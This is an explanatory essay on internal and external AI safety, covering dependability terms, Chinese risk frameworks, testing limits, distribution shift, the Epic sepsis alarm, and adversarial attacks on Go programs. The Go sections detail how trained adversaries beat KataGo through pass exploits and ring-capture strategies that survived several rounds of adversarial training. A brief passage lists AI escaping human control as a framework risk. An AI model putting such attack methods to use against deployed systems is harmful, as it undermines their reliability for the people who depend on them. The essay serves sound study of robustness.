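# Internal and external safety of AI systems: robustness, unknown situations and learning after release

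## What internal and external safety mean

The safety of an AI system depends on how the system itself works and on what happens to people when someone uses it. A system is usually safe in both respects or in neither, but it can be safe in only one, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a housing company buys a program to control the heating in its blocks of flats. The specification requires a 15 percent cut in gas use and an average temperature above 19 degrees in each building. The program meets both requirements all winter by heating the south side, where the sun helps, and leaving the north side cold. An elderly tenant whose flat is at 13 degrees ends up in hospital, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Now suppose a recycling plant uses a robot arm to pick bottles off a belt. One morning the camera software crashes and the arm stops behind its fence. The plant loses three hours of work,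 but nobody is hurt.

Internal safety means that a system works reliably as built and withstands faults, disturbances and attacks. External safety means that its use does not harm users, bystanders or society. The heating program was internally safe but externally unsafe. The robot arm had an internal fault whose only external consequence was some lost output.

Reliability is a narrower idea than safety. A reliable system consistently does what its specification requires, whether or not that is good for anyone. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the vocabulary that engineers of critical systems use. A fault is a cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake. A fault can produce an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, and an uncorrected error can lead to a failure, in which the system departs from its specified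 or "implicitly expected" behavior. They divide failures by their consequences. For example, a faulty train that stops instead of crashing has failed safely. The heating program did fail under this definition of failure, because tenants implicitly expect a heating system to keep them warm, whatever the contract says. The fault was in the specification.

### Where the terms come from

The distinction comes from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The seventh of its nine proposed ethical principles divides the safety of autonomous systems into "external safety for their environment and users", "reliability and internal robustness, e.g. against hacking", and emotional safety when people interact with machines. The group wanted developers to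 test all three strictly before release, but did not define the terms further.

Its one example, hacking, puts resistance to attack on the internal side. That makes sense if attacks are classed by where they act, which is on the system. The harm can still occur outside it. An intruder who shuts down the heating program in January exploits an internal weakness, but the tenants freeze. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a stricter usage, in which security concerns what the environment does to the system and dependability concerns what the system does to its environment. They then treat the two together, since engineers have to deal with both for most purposes. Emotional safety doesn't need a separate class under the definitions above, because a chatbot harms users when it distresses them or they come to depend on it.

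None of this vocabulary is standard. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that in their field safety is one part of dependability, alongside security and reliability, while AI researchers tend to use "safety" for everything they want from a system. The phrase "internal deployment" also causes confusion. It means only that a company uses a model inside its own organization before or instead of selling it. Such a model can still be externally unsafe, both to the company's staff and to anyone else its actions affect.

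### How China's framework sorts risks

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, makes a similar distinction in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), between risks inherent in the technology and risks that arise in its application. The inherent risks include neural networks making worse decisions when their surroundings change or someone interferes with them, and the theft or alteration of a model's parameters. The application risks include employees typing confidential data into an AI service, and criminals using AI to send phishing emails or find weaknesses in software.

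Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added a third class, "derivative" risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as the broad social and environmental effects of large-scale AI adoption. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes two of them: a marked decline in demand for traditional labor, and a growing drain on electricity, land and water. No single system causes either, and no test of one product would reveal them. They belong to external safety only in its widest sense, as harm to society.

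The classification is unclear in several places. Version 1.0 lists bias as an inherent risk, because designers and poor data introduce it, and again as an application risk, because people can use AI to label and discriminate against groups. SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks of version 2.0, so bias has appeared in every class across the two versions. Version 1.0 also lists hallucination, the tendency of a model to present false statements as fact, as an inherent risk, and again as a danger to users in fields such as medical diagnosis. TC260 seems to have listed the same event under both its cause and its effect.

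Other placements are harder to explain. Version 1.0 lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as an inherent risk, although governments impose them and they are not a property of any AI system. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, points out that version 3.0 still lists them there. Version 1.0 treats the possibility that AI escapes human control as an "ethical" application risk, and Jiang reports that version 2.0 places it among the derivative risks. One could argue, though, that a system that copies itself and gathers resources has a defect of its own. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and adds an appendix on AI agents. Its English table of contents calls the third class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

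The trouble is partly linguistic. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a model's cybersecurity and the control of political content can share a heading with accidents. They also stress that version 2.0 is non-binding guidance, though it may well shape binding standards later. Even with a better translation, some risks would still be entered twice. Internal and external safety work better as two questions to ask about the same event than as categories in which each risk must appear only once.

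### Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system

If the questions are separate, it matters where an engineer or a regulator should look for the answers. One school, whose best-known representative is the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks at the whole system in use, including its operators, its procedures and the organization around it. This view rests on accidents in which the parts met their requirements and the harm came from how they interacted. Bloomfield and Rushby, who accept the point, count the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among failures that were wholly or partly of this type. They blame analysts who draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, around the mechanism and the people who touch it. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis, widens the boundary. When Jatho and colleagues applied it to a program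 that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system for criminal justice, they found previously unrecognized social and organizational hazards in both.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a related argument about language models. (A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the software, tools and people around it.) Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The attachment makes the email malicious, but the model that writes the text never receives it. A developer who wanted a model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails. They therefore argue that the main defenses belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

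They say the claim is mainly about misuse and applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and attacks on the model. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented. The correction supports their claim, because even a seemingly obvious example of harmful output depended on facts outside the model. A developer can still avoid the difficulty by building in a refusal of every request for such images, if it decides that little is lost by doing so.

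In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. The phishing argument also depends on how much context the model receives. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the email with a link to the page has most of the context that a model drafting a single email lacks. A careful attacker could still split the work among several sessions, so the argument still holds but applies to fewer cases.

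The dependability tradition starts from a different worry, which is how anyone could know that a system is safe enough. Here the mathematics of testing is discouraging. Suppose a system fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and a tester begins with no view about λ, treating all values alike. After *n* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density *n*e^(−*n*λ), and the chance of getting through another *m* hours without failure works out as

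*n* / (*n* + *m*).

When *m* = *n*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore supports only a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand hours without one, and a lower chance over longer periods. Airliners must have catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support even a 50% chance of meeting that standard, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

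Aircraft makers get around this by examining how the system is designed and built. If that work gives them 95 percent confidence that the system has no faults, then on Bloomfield and Rushby's account, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The makers can then proceed in stages: ten thousand hours of testing may justify the hundred thousand hours that a small first fleet will fly in its first year, and that year's record helps to justify the next. This approach depends on people who understand the insides of the components. The strongest reason to look inside a system, rather than judge it only by its behavior in context, is that there will never be enough behavior to assess the risk of rare and grave failures.

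Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the same understanding of AI components is currently infeasible, because developers arrive at a neural network by experiment on a finite set of examples and the result is opaque. They propose to trust the AI component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler "guards" that check its behavior as it runs. Some of these guards are conventional software that engineers can verify. This puts much of the protection outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also want it there, but because they think the model has too little information about how it is being used.

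A defender of the system view can reply that perfect knowledge of a model's insides would not have told anyone whether an email it wrote was bait. It would not have warmed the north flats either, since the program worked exactly as its designers understood it to. Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that today's AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failures, and that guards cannot always make up for this. A guard that keeps a car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, which usually requires machine learning, so the system still depends on trusting a learned component. The system view is therefore more convincing about misuse, but evidence about the component is essential when a failure must almost never happen, and with AI that evidence is the hardest to get.

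### Robustness and distribution shift

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in its training. Suppose the heating program's developer trained it on records from three winters in which most tenants left for work at eight and came home at six. The distribution of a data set is the mix of situations in it and how often each occurs. In this data set, an occupied flat at noon is rare. Then half the tenants start working from home. This causes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. If the program is robust to this shift, it keeps the occupied flats warm at noon instead of heating them as if the tenants were out.

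A system can be robust only to a particular range of conditions. For example, it may cope with new working hours but do badly in a record frost. Deliberate attack is a special case, which is perhaps why TC260 lists attacks with specially made inputs separately in version 1.0, even though its entry on robustness already includes malicious interference. Random tests estimate how often a system goes wrong on ordinary inputs, but an attacker searches for an input that makes it go wrong, and such an input may exist even when the average error rate is low.

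Distribution shift also undermines the evidence from testing. Even for a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand uses, Bloomfield and Rushby require tests that sample at random from the mix of situations the system meets in real use, and an argument that the future will resemble the past. When the mix changes, the old results come from conditions that no longer hold.

Some shifts, such as the arrival of winter, are easy to foresee, and a developer can test for them. An unknown situation is one that the developers neither foresaw nor tested. For example, a tenant might move the temperature sensor to the shelf above the oven, so that the program receives a steady 24 degrees from a cold flat. A sensible design has a fallback for situations the system cannot handle, such as returning to a fixed schedule and alerting the caretaker. But something has to trigger the fallback, and 24 degrees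 is an ordinary reading. Nothing has broken here either, and the car industry calls freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

### Three ways a released system changes

So far we have assumed that the system stays the same while its surroundings change, but many AI systems change too. Let *x* be the input a system receives, *w* its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), and *m* whatever it has stored about earlier use. Its output is a function *f*(*x*, *w*, *m*), and data from use can alter the output by changing *w* or *m*.

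A system's weights may update while it is in use. For example, the heating program might adjust *w* every night based on that day's temperatures and complaints. No one at the developer reviews the new values before they take effect. If each building has its own copy, the copies grow more different until no two are the same, and the developer can learn less and less about the others by testing one.

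The developer may instead retrain the system. It collects usage data from all the buildings, trains new weights in its own offices and sends them out as an update. Between updates, *w* stays fixed. The main practical advantage is that the developer can test each new version before release and hold it back if necessary. The danger is that a mistake the tests miss reaches every building on the same day.

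In the remaining case, *w* never changes and *m* grows. A program might keep notes on each tenant ("Flat 12 likes it cool") and use them whenever it sets a temperature. Engineers call this program locked because its learned parameters do not change in use. Its behavior in March may still differ a great deal from its behavior in October, and a false note can do as much damage as a bad weight. A rule that covered only the weights would miss this change. All three cases are forms of continued learning, which is any change in a released system's behavior that comes from data gathered in use.

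If a system has run for a year without failures, being confident about the next year assumes that the system hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby write that before relying on past hours of operation, an engineer must rule out or account for changes such as software updates and the accumulation of stored state. Continued learning can involve both, since retraining is an update and a growing memory is accumulated state. The European Group on Ethics had asked for strict testing before release, but if a system keeps learning, those tests cover only the version that was tested.

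A frozen system is still not always the safer choice. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults during operation significantly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime. A heating company that learned about the cold north flats and changed nothing would be hard to defend. But Bishop's model covers repairs that follow the discovery of a fault. An overnight adjustment of the weights does not follow such a discovery, and somebody still has to check whether it repairs a fault or introduces one.

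## Go programs that beat experts and lose to unusual play

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. It is convenient for studying internal safety because a program that loses harms nobody. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than human professionals, but it has lost thousands of games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

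### Average, shifted and worst-case error

A system's error rate depends on which inputs a tester counts. Let *f* be the system, *x* an input and *y* the correct answer. Let *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) be 1 if the system is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let E stand for the average over many draws. If the inputs come from a distribution *P*, then

average error = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*.

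After a distribution shift the inputs come from some other distribution *Q*, as when a hospital's alarm system meets another hospital's patients. The formula stays the same:

shifted error = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q*.

For the worst case, the tester first names a set Δ of allowed disturbances. An input then counts as an error if any disturbance *δ* in the set makes the system wrong:

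worst-case error = E[max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*.

Suppose a recycling plant has to choose between two camera programs that tell glass from plastic. Program A is wrong on 1% of clean bottles and 20% of muddy ones. Program B is wrong on 4% of clean bottles and 6% of muddy ones. Normally nine bottles in ten are clean, but after heavy rain only half are. The only disturbance allowed is a small sticker anywhere on the bottle. Out of 1,000 ordinary bottles, A gets 29 wrong without a sticker, and a well-placed sticker would cause an error on another 401. For B the numbers are 42 and 58.

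| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Shifted error (after rain) | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Worst-case error (one sticker) | 43% | 10% |

Program A is better on an ordinary day, and program B is better in the other two rows. The last row may not matter much to the plant if nobody has a reason to put stickers on bottles.

In Go, the disturbance is the opponent's way of playing, and Δ contains every legal way of playing. Game theorists call the worst case a player's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. But a researcher can train an opponent and count its wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

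### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program also searches through possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the games.

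The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program that trains by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers began with early versions from KataGo's training history. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later gave KataGo more search.

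The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules in use. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. This rule, which resembles the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, was certain to prevent that specific failure but did not address any others.

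So the researchers trained an adversary against the patched program, and it learned a completely different strategy. It won all 1,048 games when patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe. When the researchers gave the unpatched program ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

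### How the weakness works on the board

Connected stones form a group, which stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. A player who fills the last of these points captures the whole group. The adversary places some stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with ordinary moves, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

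KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. The network may use a simple method to judge whether a group is safe, passing counts of empty points from stone to neighboring stone. He thought this method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The method would fail on rare shapes such as a ring. He was over 70% confident in this general account.

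People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free stones at the start. Other players repeated the attack on KataGo and on four other strong programs. The adversary itself was less successful against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

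Nine stones is an enormous head start. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Many experts had thought before the match that even one win would be a success. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans cannot beat AI in an even game. The two matches used different versions of KataGo, but the contrast shows that a program's worst-case strength can be far below its ordinary strength.

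### Defenses and new attacks

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which a developer finds inputs that fool the system, adds them to the training data and trains again. In the formulas above, the developer looks for weights that minimize the worst-case error. Nobody can try every disturbance in Δ, so an attack program searches for ones that cause large errors, and the system learns from the ones the program finds.

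In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether Go programs could be made more robust. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, that nobody could beat using little computing power, and that could use extra search to overcome its remaining weaknesses.

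Tseng and colleagues first tested KataGo's own defense, which was by then a year old. It stopped the original adversary, but a newly trained opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing as KataGo. This opponent won without a ring, by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Another new opponent still used rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng's team then trained another ring-builder, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

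Next they ran a nine-round arms race. In each round the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played the earlier defenders, won 81% at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race did provide some protection. All these attackers used rings, which differed in size, position or contents. A human would find each variant about equally easy to handle, but the defender had to learn them separately.

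The last defense changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, and this might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an opponent adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same weaknesses.

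Adversarial training has had similar results outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. After adversarial training, the attack's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. Accuracy on undisturbed data also fell slightly, from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker then found a different weakness.

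### Whether newer and larger networks are safer

Some later work suggests that the type of network does matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the attack's success probability fell from 70.44% against a purely convolutional network to 23.91% against the mixed one. These networks learned from human games, so the comparison doesn't cover networks trained through self-play. The test also used a fixed attack, and earlier defenses had passed tests of that kind before a new opponent beat them.

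KataGo has since adopted transformers as well. In July 2026, its training site announced the first official release that supports them, and in August it began using them for self-play. The transformer networks are stronger than the older ones, but the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. These ratings measure average strength against familiar opponents and don't show whether someone could train an adversary to beat the new networks.

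The evidence also does not show that larger networks are more robust. The May 2023 network that lost 47% of its games had 60 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the network that Wang and colleagues first attacked, and it had also trained on rings. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined simpler self-play programs, mostly for small poker games, and found that longer training did not fix their weakness. In that study, the attacker removed some of the player's possible moves, which a Go opponent cannot do. A new version of a language model can also be less robust than the one it replaces. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below the Opus 4.8 level in Fable 5.1.

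### Certified bounds

An attack may fail because the system is robust or because the attacker was unskilled. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no disturbance in a specified set can change the system's answer.

For example, suppose a simple classifier measures two properties of a bottle, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b*, and answers "glass" if the score is above zero. One bottle scores 3. If a disturbance can change each measurement by at most *ε*, the score can fall by at most 2*ε* + *ε* = 3*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the score stays at 1.5 or higher, so no disturbance of that size can change the answer, including untested ones. With *ε* = 1, the score can fall to zero, and the proof fails.

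For a neural network, software can carry such ranges through the layers one at a time. The ranges tend to widen as they pass through, so the proof often fails even when no allowed disturbance could change the network's answer. The share of test inputs without a proof of a correct answer is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case error rate for the whole test set, and the share on which attacks succeed is a lower bound.

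Neither bound applies outside Δ. A proof about small changes in the measurements does not cover an upside-down bottle if turning it over changes them by more than *ε*. Adversarial training provides a weaker assurance, because it gives good results on the disturbances the attack program found but no proof about the others in Δ. In Go, Δ would have to contain every legal strategy, which is why a defense against known rings failed against new ones.

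### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series of documents, ISO/IEC 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, a full standard (ISO, 2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which include certified bounds. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods, which estimate robustness from samples. BSI (2026) published the British copy of the Part 3 draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, in February 2026. ISO has since closed the vote on the draft but still lists it as under development.

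Each part of the series covers methods, and none includes a minimum level of robustness. A company that follows the series will know how to test a claim such as "no sticker of this size changes the answer", but someone still has to decide which stickers matter and how many errors are too many. Legislators have also left much of this undecided, although the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be robust.

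### Whether a contrived opponent matters

One could object that these results have little bearing on ordinary use. The adversary was a program that trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor to find one trick. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A player who uses KataGo to review their games will almost never see a ring, so the average error is the right measure for that player.

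The objection that bad inputs are rare holds as long as nobody gains from causing the failure. Once somebody does, the past frequency of those inputs no longer predicts how often they will occur. Rings were very rare before the attack became known, but afterwards a person could create one and win in more than nine games out of ten. An attacker who cannot practice on a commercial program could practice on a free one and then use the same trick against the commercial one, as human players did with several Go programs.

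Even without an attacker, a shortcut that fails on one input in 10,000 will cause about 100 mistakes a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does, which is a question of external safety.

Another reason to take the result seriously is that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game that it lost. A fallback triggered by a drop in that estimate would often have started too late to save the ring.

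The studies do not show how often a car or a medical device would fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their adversary could train indefinitely against a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defense that keeps updating while the attacker is still learning. Human players already do something like this. Shin lost the first game of his match against KataGo after it played an unusual second move, which he thought slightly bad but which made his month of preparation useless. He won the next two games, although KataGo opened the last one with yet another corner strategy.

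## A hospital sepsis alarm tested outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which a patient's reaction to an infection makes their organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever or a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of all patients in the United States, offers hospitals a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Nobody is trying to fool this program, so its worst-case error matters less than KataGo's. The main danger is that hospitals use it on patients who differ from those in its training data.

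### How the alarm works

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model uses logistic regression. It multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. Epic chose the weights for this locked model using records of 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

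The program calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts staff to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. It would be 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

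### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The program's AUC was only 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the program produced alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases with an alert, was 33%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives its specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that had no alert, as 83%.

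An alarm is most useful for patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. The program flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the threshold was too low for ward doctors and nurses, although it would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. It also said that each hospital has to set its own threshold, and that in real use the program would probably have caught those 183 patients. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but the program would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also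 cannot explain the low AUC, which takes all thresholds into account.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Differing definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and did not give the program credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he said its analysis wasn't wrong.

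The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the program appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. Another Michigan team later tested the program using only scores from before treatment began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that this restriction reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) suggests in its title that the program had been relying on clinicians' suspicions.

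Other hospitals had mixed results. One study that used diagnostic codes found an AUC of 0.83, as high as Epic's best figure. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 encounters and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation among the three studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance.

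### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees instead of using a fixed weight for each item. A hospital can retrain it on its own past records before switching it on. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the new version. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the team set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were true, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

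These figures leave out some patients, including 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the team followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as missed, the program's sensitivity there would be about 42% rather than 60%.

Dutta's team tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing the scores to staff. The same scores had an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the research definition used in training), 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's, and 0.85 under the CDC's. Under Sepsis-3, the program did no worse when the team counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. The new version seems to have largely fixed the old problem, but its AUC fell to 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign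 that staff suspected sepsis.

In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results from testing the new version at three hospitals near Boston without local retraining. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores earlier false alarms. But nurses receive alerts without knowing when sepsis will start. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

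Dutta and colleagues found a much higher AUC of 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight-hour period. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Tuttle's team also compared patients at the same point in their stays, so their AUC was not raised by the fact that high scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival.

The new version is clearly better than the old one, but most of its alarms are still false. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

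### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be a patient's record, and let *y* be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise. A new hospital can differ from the old one in its mix of patients, *p*(*x*), in how common sepsis is, *p*(*y*), or in the chance of sepsis given a particular record, *p*(*y* | *x*).

The mix of patients changed abruptly when COVID-19 arrived. Hospitals canceled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the new disease may also have changed what the usual signs of sepsis meant. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the share with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, so the total number of alerts rose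 by 43%. The researchers didn't measure how many of these alerts were true.

Sepsis rates also vary between hospitals. In the four-system comparison, 7.1% of patient encounters at Oregon Health & Science University involved sepsis, compared with 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The new version had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon (0.92 against 0.85), but a smaller share of its alarms there were true (20% against 26%).

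The relation between signs and disease can differ even within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine departments of one hospital. White blood cell counts and other common signs of infection did not distinguish sepsis patients from the rest in some departments, and only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine. Some of these differences may reflect the size of the departments, since a real association is harder to detect among fewer patients. But there are also medical reasons to expect differences. For example, chemotherapy lowers white cell counts, so a low count on a cancer ward can come from the treatment rather than from sepsis.

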